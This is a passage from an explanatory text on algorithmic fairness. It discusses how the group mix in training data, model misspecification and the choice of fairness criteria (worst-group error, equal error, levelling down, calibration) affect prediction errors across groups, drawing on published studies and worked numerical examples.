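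This result depends on the model class being right. A misspecified model with unlimited data has its lowest average error when the training mix matches the population, because training then minimises that average. If B made up 20% of the population in the two-group example, raising its share of the data to a third would cut the line's error on B from 3.41 to 1.19, but the average error would rise from 2.22 to 2.38. Extra data from a small group can therefore lower both the group's error and the average error when the model is well specified, but with a misspecified model the modeller has to choose between the two unless she also reweights the cases.

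### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students and the census income data. They kept the total number of training cases fixed for each dataset and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, with ten repetitions.

The average error rose steeply only when a group's share of the data was near an extreme. This happened for the photographs when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data, and for the skin lesions when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. Between the extremes, the average error hardly changed, but the errors of the two groups often changed considerably. A modeller can therefore often make predictions more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other with little effect on the average error.

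The fitted exponent on a group's own cases, p, varied widely. It was about 0.5 for the photographs, so quadrupling a group's cases would halve the first term. Halving the term would take 32 times as many cases for older patients' skin lesions, where p was 0.20, and about 12,000 times as many for reviews of history books, where it was 0.074. In the three datasets without images, q was larger than p for every group, so the part of the error that anyone's cases can reduce shrank faster than the part that only the group's own cases can reduce. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the exact values literally, since many combinations of parameters fit such curves about equally well.

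They also tried using the formula to plan training sets. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the formula and computed the mix that should minimise the error of the genre with the higher error. Training sets with this mix gave a lower worst-group error than sets with equal shares or population shares, and the average error did not rise. But the recommended mix depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. Over ten pilots, the recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for one of 40,000.

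Adding data can also make a model worse. The skin-lesion collection combines several studies, and one of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. Rolf and colleagues trained a model with and without SONIC and tested both versions on images from the other studies. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.890 with the SONIC images and 0.905 without them. The formula can't produce this result, because adding cases from another group leaves its first term unchanged and reduces its second, so a group's error can never rise.

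### When balancing helps and when it fails

Balanced data help in some tasks. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of faked talking videos that were trained on sets of 4,743 videos with different demographic mixes. The balanced sets generally led to better detection and smaller gaps between groups. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that a face dataset built to fill demographic gaps cut the largest difference between racial groups in true positive rate (the share of actual positives that a model identifies) by more than half. Overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the older datasets, because those favoured the majority groups.

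In other experiments, even removing a group altogether usually had little effect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight combinations of dataset and group, then tested the models on data that still contained it. The gap in true positive rates grew significantly in only two cases, from 0.08 to 0.21 for women in the census income data and from 0.01 to 0.06 for women's chest X-rays. In the census data, almost all of the increase came from removing the last fifth of the women, since the gap was only 0.09 when a fifth remained.

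Wrong labels did more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels of women in the census data to negative, the gap reached 0.21, the same as with no women in the data. With that much label bias, the gap was smaller without the disadvantaged group than with it in six of the eight cases. They conclude that adding people from such groups without checking their labels can harm those groups. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of wrong labels, because most of the six differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The clearest difference, for unmarried people in the census data, also appeared in a weaker form when the labels were correct.

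The models for the census data were logistic regressions, which are simple and very likely misspecified, yet most gaps hardly changed with the mix of groups in the data. A wrong model class harms a rare group only if the group's best-fitting model in that class differs from everyone else's. If two groups have similar inputs, and their outcomes depend on those inputs in much the same way, the best model in the class for one group is also nearly the best for the other.

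One group can also have all the errors when the groups have equal shares of the data. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example with 101 people in four groups of almost equal size. All the young men and old women have the condition, and none of the young women or old men do. A linear classifier that adds a score for sex to a score for age cannot represent this pattern. The best such classifier misclassifies all 24 young women and no one else. Adding a term for the combination of age and sex helps, but balancing the sample does not.

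They also found the effect in real data, on 1,152 patients screened for sleep apnoea. Adding sex and age group to a logistic regression lowered the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that when two groups share one well-specified linear predictor fitted to limited data, the same error in its coefficients can raise one group's prediction error more, because the groups' inputs differ, as in the two-group example. In practice, balancing remains a strong baseline. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, describe it as often the best method for narrowing gaps. But in chest X-rays they found that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps between men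 and women, which differed strongly between datasets.

### Testing a group's share directly

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025, since revised), Alloula, Jones and colleagues investigated what distinguishes the groups whose share of the data matters. They trained neural networks to recognise even digits, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, malignant skin lesions and toxic online comments. They then fine-tuned each network by continuing its training on new data. For each pair of groups, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each mix nine times, using every combination of three starting networks and three random draws of the data.

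They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share of the data increased. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy is 14 percentage points higher when the group supplies all the data than when it supplies none. The network for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data had included none from that source. The table gives some slopes, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

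| Data | Groups compared | Slope, whole network retrained | Slope, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions | Trunk or limbs | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Online comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.004 | 0.001 |
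| Chest X-rays | White or non-white patients | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The random split of the skin images should have a slope of zero, so differences of about 0.01 in that dataset are probably noise. The effects are much smaller when only the last layer changes, because the rest of the network keeps what it learned earlier from both groups.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations. A group's share might matter more if the group was rare in the initial training data, if the network started out inaccurate on it, or if one outcome was much more common than the other within it. None predicted the effect consistently. For example, patients with tubes or other support devices were a small part of the initial X-ray data, but adding more images of them hardly improved predictions for them. Initial accuracy and the balance of outcomes were both strongly correlated with the effect for the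 online comments (0.93 and −0.95 across 12 groups), but all three correlations were close to zero for the skin lesions. A modeller with a new dataset would not know in advance which case applied.

They also tried to fit the formula of Rolf and colleagues to their results and found the parameters unstable. For women and men in the X-ray data, the estimates of τ were around 3,000, with a standard deviation of almost 14,000. A power law is hard to fit when a group's error does not change with its share of the data.

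### Groups that look alike to the network

A neural network's earlier layers turn an image or text into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and its last layer uses this list to predict the outcome. According to the latent separation hypothesis, a group's share of the data matters to the extent that the two groups have different representations. If ill women and ill men have nearly the same representations, the network also learns to recognise ill women from images of men.

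Alloula and colleagues measure separation by the total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_S|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|$$

The total variation distance between two groups is the largest difference between them in the probability that a representation falls in the same set S. It is 0 if the groups' distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The groups are compared separately among cases with each outcome, so that a difference in how common the disease is does not count as separation.

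Let the distance be at most ε for both outcomes. Take two models with the same earlier layers, whose last layers were trained on different mixes of the groups. Alloula and colleagues prove that for either group a,

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|$$

Acc′ and Acc″ are the two models' accuracies, averaged over ill and healthy cases. The proof starts from the set S of representations that a model's last layer labels "ill". The share of ill patients in group a whose representations fall in S is within ε of the share among all ill patients, and the same holds for healthy patients. Each model's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.002, the two models' accuracies on the group differ by at most 10.2 percentage points.

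The bound guarantees that the mix matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters much when separation is high. It was uninformative for the skin lesions, where even random splits had an estimated distance above 0.25, which allows a change of more than 50 points. The estimates were probably this high because the test set had only 1,000 images. Alloula and colleagues also computed the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. The distance between complete representations can be larger than this average, so the computed values are better read as a guide than as a guarantee.

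The distances between groups were a good guide to how much each group's share of the data mattered. On the digits, the researchers coloured the images red or green and asked the network to tell even from odd. The distance between digits below five and higher digits was 0.17, about twice that between red and green images. Accuracy on a range of digits fell sharply as its share shrank, while the share of each colour made almost no difference. On the real datasets, distance correlated with the effect of the groups' shares, including when the researchers retrained the whole network or started from scratch (correlations from 0.33 to 0.93).

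They then tested whether separation is a cause by adding a penalty on it during the initial X-ray training. Separation fell by about 13% and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But the slope was already small, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty is not a way to make a network fairer. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that a stronger version of the penalty, which makes representations identical across groups regardless of outcome, limits accuracy whenever the outcome is more common in one group. The entire loss of accuracy can fall on one group.

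The hypothesis can help researchers decide what data to collect. Alloula and colleagues measured the separation between groups in two large networks that other researchers had trained on over a million images each. The separation was largest between types of X-ray procedure and view, and smaller between ages, ethnic groups and sexes. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by procedure or view raised group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The hypothesis does not identify the best mix of groups. The tests also covered only yes-or-no outcomes and pairs of broad groups, so a small effect for "white or non-white" does not show that the mix within "non-white" is harmless.

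### Separation and the misfit of a single rule

In the two-group example, B's predictions were poor because the model had to use one slope for both groups. Latent separation seems to be only partly the neural-network counterpart of that failure. This comparison is an interpretation, as Alloula and colleagues do not describe latent separation in those terms.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of an outcome y for an image x as an average over groups a:

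$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

If the image reveals the patient's group, p(a | x) is close to 0 or 1, and a flexible network can learn a separate rule for each group. A rare group's problem is then that the network has few cases from which to learn its rule. If the image contains no information about the group, the network applies the same average of the groups' rules to every patient, weighted by their shares of the data, and this compromise harms a rare group.

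Jones and Glocker support this with an experiment in which they relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative and compared eleven combinations of medical dataset and group. Where a classifier could not easily identify the group from the image, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the correct labels of the other group outweighed them. As the groups became easier to identify, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

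Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, study the case where the network cannot tell the groups apart. Their two groups have the same distribution of inputs, but the coefficients relating inputs to outcome differ. They chose identical input distributions as the worst case, since a large model might otherwise tell the groups apart and in effect model them separately. They call the part of the minority's error that results from the differing coefficients the "misspecification error term". With a plain linear regression and unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are the average of the two groups' coefficients, weighted by the groups' shares. If the majority supplies 80% of the cases, the minority's squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 times the squared difference between the groups' true outcomes, and the majority's is 0.2² = 0.04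 times that squared difference.

The distance that Alloula and colleagues use is high in both situations, because it compares groups among people with the same outcome. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to a single feature that is either high or low, and each value is equally common in groups A and B. In A the patients with high values are ill, and in B those with low values are. The feature doesn't help predict a patient's group, but the distance is 1 because all the ill patients in A have high values and none of those in B do. A single rule for both groups will fit whichever group supplies more data and be wrong about everyone in the other, whether there are a thousand cases or a million. With the digits, a network trained without any sevens needs some, and it can learn them without getting the twos wrong.

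A modeller therefore cannot tell from a high distance whether the group needs more data or a better model. Trying different sample sizes might show which, because a shortage shrinks as the dataset grows, while a compromise remains. In the X-ray experiments, the mix mattered slightly more when the fine-tuning sets were smaller, which is weak evidence, from one dataset, that shortage was part of the cause. The distance also differs from the ease of identifying a group. Jones and Glocker could identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.986 on one dataset), but Alloula and colleagues found that the share of women had almost no effect in the same collection. Representing sex does little to help a network find fluid around the lungs.

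### Many mixes work almost as well as balance

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether balanced data are the only good choice. It considers four groups, defined by the outcome and one other attribute. In the Waterbirds photographs, for instance, the outcome is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the attribute is the background (water or land). Waterbirds mostly appear on water, so a network may learn to classify the background and misclassify waterbirds photographed on land.

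In a simplified model with normally distributed features, researchers computed the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 49³ = 117,649 training mixes of four groups (waterbirds and landbirds, each on land or water). The test set always had equal numbers from each group. Balanced training data gave an accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 0.918, including some that were far from balanced. For example, if the two kinds of bird are equally common and 80% of each appear on land, the groups make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the data. The background then doesn't help predict the bird, so the best classifier ignores it, as it would with balanced data. This calculation assumes unlimited data, and in a small sample the two 10% groups could still have too few cases.

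Experiments on three image datasets and one dataset of online comments, with 343 mixes for each dataset, gave similar results. Many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

Pan and colleagues also derive the change in the mix that raises predicted accuracy fastest. Calculating this change requires estimating how easily the network can recognise the outcome and the other attribute, but not the many training runs needed to fit Rolf and colleagues' formula. From three unbalanced starting points, changing the mix in this direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance. The researchers chose these starting points because the two directions differed there, so the average advantage over all starting points is probably smaller.

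They used the same method to choose a target for resampling, which repeats or discards existing cases. On an artificial version of Waterbirds, repeating cases until the groups were balanced gave an average accuracy over the four groups of 0.768 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.366. Repeating cases to reach the new target gave 0.821 and 0.541. The paper reports an even larger gain in average accuracy from discarding cases, but its figures for discarding cases until the groups were balanced cannot be right, because the worst group's accuracy (0.837) is higher than the average of all four (0.777).

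The theory covers only a few yes-or-no attributes, because the calculations quickly become harder with more groups. It also optimises average accuracy over the groups. Accuracy on the worst group also rose in these experiments, but Pan and colleagues have not proved that it always does.

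## When unequal error counts as unfair

Rolf and colleagues chose a mix of book reviews to help the genre with the highest error, whereas Pan and colleagues looked for mixes that raised the average accuracy over all groups. Deciding between such aims is partly a moral question. People who object to a gap in accuracy often have an argument like this in mind:

1. The people who gathered the data under-sampled a group.
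2. The model makes larger errors on that group because of the under-sampling.
3. Those errors matter to the group's members.
4. The people who gathered the data could have done otherwise.

If all four premises are true, the gap is unfair. They seem to hold for Rotterdam's young welfare recipients. The training data included far too few of them, an unfounded investigation is a burden, and the city could have picked people at random, as it later planned to do. The premise about larger errors is still a presumption, because the city never released the outcomes. In other cases, one of the premises is false.

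### Under-sampling without larger errors

In the two-group example, where the modeller fits a straight line to a curve, B is half of the target population. If B supplies a quarter of the training data, it is under-sampled by a factor of two, yet the line's error is the same for both groups. If B supplies half, neither group is under-sampled, but the error is much larger for A than for B. So under-sampling doesn't always produce a larger error, and a group can have a larger error without being under-sampled.

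According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, "fair representation" might require either that the data match the population or that they contain enough cases from every group to make the model equally reliable for all of them. In the example, 50% of the data would come from B under the first requirement and 25% under the second.

The encyclopedia also describes face-recognition software that worked less well for women. Some researchers traced the gap to training on photographs of celebrities. Female celebrities wear more makeup than other women, so the software learned to treat makeup as a sign of a female face. Equal numbers of women and men in the data would not have prevented this, because the under-sampled group was women without makeup. According to the encyclopedia, it is unsettled whether such an inaccuracy is also unfair. The answer might depend on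 whether the inaccuracy results from unjust beauty standards or on how serious its consequences are.

### Which errors matter

Squared error is the same whether a prediction is too high or too low by a given amount. Suppose the outcome is the number of hours of home care a person needs each week, and a council grants whatever the model predicts. With balanced data, members of A need 1 hour and get 2.8, while members of B need 9 hours and get 8.4. A's squared error is nine times B's, but only B's members get less care than they need.

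The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Some philosophers and lawyers point out that the same mistakes would look much less unfair if a high score led to helpful services instead of jail. The philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm from errors in each group, so if mistakenly high bail hurts one group more, that group should have a different cut-off.

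Defenders of COMPAS argued that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. A model cannot have both this property and equal error rates unless its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and a model flags 80% of those who would and 20% of those who wouldn't. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are correct. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so half are correct. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues for replacing "formal" definitions of fairness like these two, which rest on isolated metrics, with a "substantive" one.

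### Which errors someone could have avoided

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They consider the injustice worse if the gap has an objectionable cause, such as the model learning from an unjust past, or if a powerful organisation uses the model. They consider it milder if the gap is an innocent statistical artefact.

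The philosopher Brian Hedden disagrees that fairness depends on such background facts. He argues that calibration within groups is the only common statistical criterion necessary for fairness. It requires that, among people with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score in every group. For a numerical outcome, the average outcome among people with a given prediction must equal the prediction in every group. In the two-group example, this requires a slope of 1 for A and a slope of 3 for B, so no single line is calibrated for both groups. The class y = bx² is calibrated for both when b = 1. By Hedden's criterion, every line is therefore unfair to at least one group, while Lazar and Stone would first ask whether A or B is a disadvantaged group.

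Whether unequal error was avoidable also depends on how heavy a burden the alternative would have imposed and who would have borne it. Random investigations in Rotterdam would have burdened thousands of innocent people. If the model class is wrong, the person who could have avoided the unequal error may be the modeller who chose to fit a line, since no way of gathering data makes one line fit both groups.

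### Four criteria and one line

The argument so far assumes that everyone knows which gap to measure. There are at least four candidates. Equal error requires the error R_g to be the same for every group g. The worst-group criterion, also called minimax fairness, instead selects the rule whose highest group error is lowest:

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \max_g\, R_g(f)$$

Excess error is the part of a group's error above the lowest that any rule could achieve for it from the recorded inputs, R*_g:

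$$E_g(f)=R_g(f)-R_g^{*}$$

Parity of predictions requires the average prediction, or the share of positive predictions, to be the same in every group, regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

In the example, minimising the average error on the target gives a slope of 2.8, with an error of 3.24 for A and 0.36 for B. For slopes between 1 and 3, A's error (b − 1)² rises with b and B's error 9(3 − b)² falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens when b − 1 = 3(3 − b), which gives b = 2.5 and an error of 2.25 for each group. The modeller can reach this slope by drawing 25% of the data from B, but the average error rises from 1.8 to 2.25. No allocation removes the trade-off, because every change of slope in this range lowers one group's error and raises the other's. A richer class, such as y = bx², removes it.

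A modeller can also compromise by capping every group's error and minimising the average error subject to that cap, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Minimax Group Fairness*. With a cap of 2.5, the slope is 2.58, B's error is 1.58 and the average is 2.04. Letting the worst group's error rise by 0.25 thus undoes almost half of the increase in the average.

The line predicts b for A and 3b for B, so it satisfies parity of predictions only if b = 0. The errors are then 1 and 81. The true relationship violates parity even though it predicts every outcome exactly. Parity can still be desirable, for example when past injustice caused the difference in outcomes, but it does not show whether a model predicts well for anyone.

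Equal error and the lowest worst-group error coincide here for a general reason. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single training mix achieves both if two conditions hold. Raising a group's share of the data must lower the error on that group, and the best classifier for each group must have a lower error on that group than on any other. In one of the paper's simulations, the two classes were twice as far apart in one group as in the other, and the best mix took about 23% of the data from this easier group.

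### When one group is harder to predict

The second condition fails if one group's outcomes are much noisier than the other's. If B's outcomes have random noise with a variance of 9 and A's have none, no rule can get B's error below 9, and the criteria that previously led to the same choice now lead to different ones.

| Aim | Slope | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 2.8 | 3.24 | 9.36 | 6.30 |
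| Lowest worst-group excess error | 2.5 | 2.25 | 11.25 | 6.75 |
| Lowest worst-group error | 3.0 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.50 |
| Equal error | 3.0, with random noise added to A's predictions | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

To minimise the worst-group error, the modeller must take all the data from B, because B's error is higher than A's at every slope. A modeller who insists on equal errors therefore has to deliberately worsen A's predictions, without improving B's. Even the correct model, y = x², has errors of 0 for A and 9 for B, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the line with worsened predictions to the correct model.

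Chen and colleagues prove in general that if the noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without worse predictions for someone or additional information. They recommend looking for that information. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows for linear regression that noise in the inputs also causes gaps that neither more cases nor separate models for each group will close. It suggests measuring the same input several times to estimate the noise and correct for it. The clinic could take three blood-pressure readings per patient instead of one.

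Excess error has the advantage of not blaming the modeller for what nobody could predict, but it is measured from the lowest achievable error, and that minimum depends on which inputs somebody decided to record. The philosopher David Grant observes that poor people who would repay a loan often have trouble showing it, because the facts on file are those of a poor neighbourhood. He calls this "evidentiary unfairness". A bank with such files could have no excess error for poor applicants and still treat them unfairly, if a better questionnaire would have identified the reliable ones.

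### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to describe achieving equality by making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Their example is a system that screens for lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can reclassify Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after they have done this as far as they can, they can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, but then more white patients go undiagnosed and no Black patient benefits.

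Standard fairness methods tend towards this because they look for the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint. Changing the predictions the model is least confident about reduces accuracy only a little, so these methods lose the least accuracy by changing some in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a popular toolkit, Fairlearn, on the census income data with three fairness criteria. Each time, it improved the measured rate for the disadvantaged group and worsened it for the other.

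Requiring equal error can make every group worse off. Diana and colleagues compared the worst-group criterion with equal error on records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by ProPublica, with groups defined by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under the worst-group criterion and from 0.38 to 0.39 under equal error. These are errors on the training data, but both rules used the same kind of classifier, so the comparison is reasonably fair. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that adjusting cut-offs to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every subgroup. A rule with equal error rates cannot give any group a lower error than the lowest achievable for the group that is hardest to predict.

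The problem also arises in practice. Meta changed how it delivers certain ads to comply with a legal settlement. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the change improved the settlement's metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself even if it benefits nobody. A notorious example of levelling down is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down is rarely justified for predictions, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. They accept it in some other cases. For example, a college might cut lavish funding for men's sports because it cannot afford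 to match it for women. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences for a time in support of same-sex couples.

That last point holds only if the model can fit both groups well. A line through the origin can't, so accuracy for one group has to be traded against accuracy for the other. Moving the slope from 2.8 to 2.5 raises B's error, but it is the only way to lower A's, so it transfers accuracy from B to A and is not levelling down.

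Several criteria avoid levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate, such as a share of cancers that the system must find in every group, which fits the view that everyone should have enough. The worst-group criterion resembles John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends it by also minimising the second-highest group error, then the third, and so on. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) note that a strong penalty on inequality can favour scores of 1, 1 and 1 for three groups over scores of 2, 3 and 4. Adding up the logarithms of the scores instead gives extra weight to the groups that do worst, but still ranks 2, 3 and 4 higher because every group does better.

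A model can satisfy these criteria trivially if they cover only one kind of error. For example, a model that never flags anyone has no false positives in any group. In the Broward County data, Diana and colleagues reduced the false positive rate to zero in every group, but the overall error was then 0.44. When they capped the rate at 5% instead, the overall error was 0.39.

### People who belong to no named group

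The clinic's adaptive tests went only to its youngest and oldest patients, and its line predicted twice the true loss of kidney function for patients in the middle. Middle-aged people are not a systematically disadvantaged group, so Lazar and Stone's principle does not apply to them. But some complaints of unfairness don't compare one person with another. A patient can object that the clinic judged her less accurately than it should have, whatever it did for others. Her case is strong, because fitting a curve and testing a few middle-aged patients would have solved the problem.

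Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman take a narrower view. They see no special moral problem in one lender's arbitrary decision, but they think it matters morally when the same arbitrariness excludes someone everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank that turns down a reliable borrower called Jamila because its data happen to contain several defaulters of that name. If all lenders train on the same data, she cannot borrow anywhere.

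To protect such people, a modeller first has to find them. Chen and colleagues propose clustering people with similar inputs and looking for clusters in which the error differs greatly between protected groups. A modeller could also look for clusters with high error, whatever group their members belong to. The worst-group criterion can also cover overlapping groups, such as women, older people and older women. It can't cover every possible group, because some group will always consist of exactly the people the model got wrong.

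### Simple models have losers

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study how simple rules affect disadvantaged groups. In their model, a college ranks applicants, and a simple rule gives the same score to everyone who matches on a few features. Suppose 100 applicants have the same grades, 60 from an advantaged group and 40 from a disadvantaged one. Thirty of the advantaged applicants and ten of the disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays, and only those 40 would do well. A college that doesn't read essays and has ten places must choose at random. On average, it admits four people who would do well and four from the disadvantaged group. If it instead admits the ten disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, it does better on both counts.

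They prove that such an improvement exists for every simple rule of this kind that averages together people of different ability. The proof does not show that every kind of added complexity helps. For example, if the college read everyone's essays and drew lots among the 40 strong ones, all ten admitted students would do well, but on average only 2.5 would come from the disadvantaged group.

Their other result is that dropping a feature to simplify a rule gives a college a reason to discriminate. A college that reads essays has no reason to consider an applicant's group, but if it ignores essays, it can raise its success rate from 40% to 50% by admitting only advantaged applicants. Half of the advantaged applicants wrote strong essays, compared with a quarter of the others.

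The theorem does not cover the line y = bx, which is simple in a different way, and the theorem measures equity by who is admitted rather than by errors. Choosing a line still disadvantages members of A when the data are balanced and members of B when 2% of the data come from B. A modeller may still have good reasons to keep a model simple, such as a shortage of cases.

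## Measuring error where there is little data

Applying any fairness criterion requires knowing how large each group's error is. A modeller usually measures this by testing the model on labelled cases kept out of training. If the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, a group that is rare in training is also rare in the test.

Suppose that a test set contains 980 cases from group A and 20 from group B, although B makes up half of the target distribution. The model misclassifies 5% of A and 20% of B. The measured error is 5.3%, but the error on the target distribution is 12.5%. If the model misclassified 60% of B, the measured error would still be only 6.1%.

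Measuring B's error separately gives only a rough estimate with so few cases. Four mistakes in 20 cases give an error rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 43.7% (by the Clopper-Pearson method, which suits small counts). B's error could be close to A's or more than eight times as high. If B's true error rate is 20%, a sample of 20 cases has a 7% chance of containing at most one mistake, which would make B look no worse than A. To measure B's error to within 5 percentage points, the modeller needs about 250 cases from B, or about 12,500 in total if she keeps gathering test cases in the same way.

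An audit of a model's average failure rate can approve a model that fails badly on a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives an example with a failure limit of 5%. The model fails on 15% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of the population, and on 2% of all other cases. An audit of 400 random cases approves this model 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always does. An auditor would need 31,200 random cases, about 312 of them from the group, to have an 80% chance of showing that a group of this size is within the limit when it is.

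A modeller who knows the density ratios can use them to weight the test cases, as she might weight training cases. In the example, each B case gets a weight of 25 and each A case about 0.51. The weighted error is right on average, but a single mistake on B now moves it by 2.5 percentage points. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reports simulations in which some patients were more likely than others to have labels. The unweighted estimates were too high when easy cases were more likely to have labels, and too low when hard cases were. In both settings, selection depended only on recorded inputs, and weighting recovered the true performance.

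Adaptive sampling makes the problem worse because the modeller often has no labels for testing except those it selected. She may use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) tested this with 30 labelled cases. Cross-validation greatly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the cases lay near the decision boundary, as in uncertainty sampling, and overestimated it with other selection patterns.

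### Is the model class wrong?

A high error for one group can also come from noise or too few cases, so the modeller needs to check the model class separately.

The simplest check is to average the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, in each region. In the two-group example, with 20 of 1,000 cases from B and a noise variance of 1, the line y = bx has an average residual of about −0.31 in A and +5.07 in B. Chance alone would move these averages by only about 0.03 and 0.22. So 20 cases are more than enough to show that the line is wrong for B, although they would be too few to estimate an error rate of 20% precisely. The number of cases the check needs depends on the size of the misfit relative to the noise.

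The check cannot work without outcomes. When the clinic chose its tests by expected information gain, it tested only its youngest and oldest patients. The line y = x is right on average at both ages, so the average residuals there are zero. In the middle of the age range, where the line predicts twice the true loss of kidney function, the clinic has no residuals. Wrong labels can also hide a problem. With the faulty instrument that recorded 6 instead of 9, the residuals for B were close to zero because the model had learned the instrument's mistake.

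Formal specification tests use the whole dataset at once. The econometrician Halbert White published a well-known one in *Econometrica*, Volume 50, Issue 1 (1982). It relies on the fact that there are two ways to calculate the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. One uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The other uses the squared gradient of each case's log-likelihood at those values. If the class contains the truth, the two results agree on average. For the line y = bx with a noise variance known to be 1, they are

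$$I_{\text{curvature}}=\mathbb{E}[x^2],\qquad I_{\text{gradient}}=\mathbb{E}\big[x^2(y-bx)^2\big]$$

When B makes up 2% of the data, the curvature calculation for the line y = bx gives 0.98 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16, but the gradient calculation gives 5.88, so the model class must be wrong. For y = bx², both calculations give 2.6. If the modeller had data only on A, both would give 1 for the line, and the test would not detect the misspecification.

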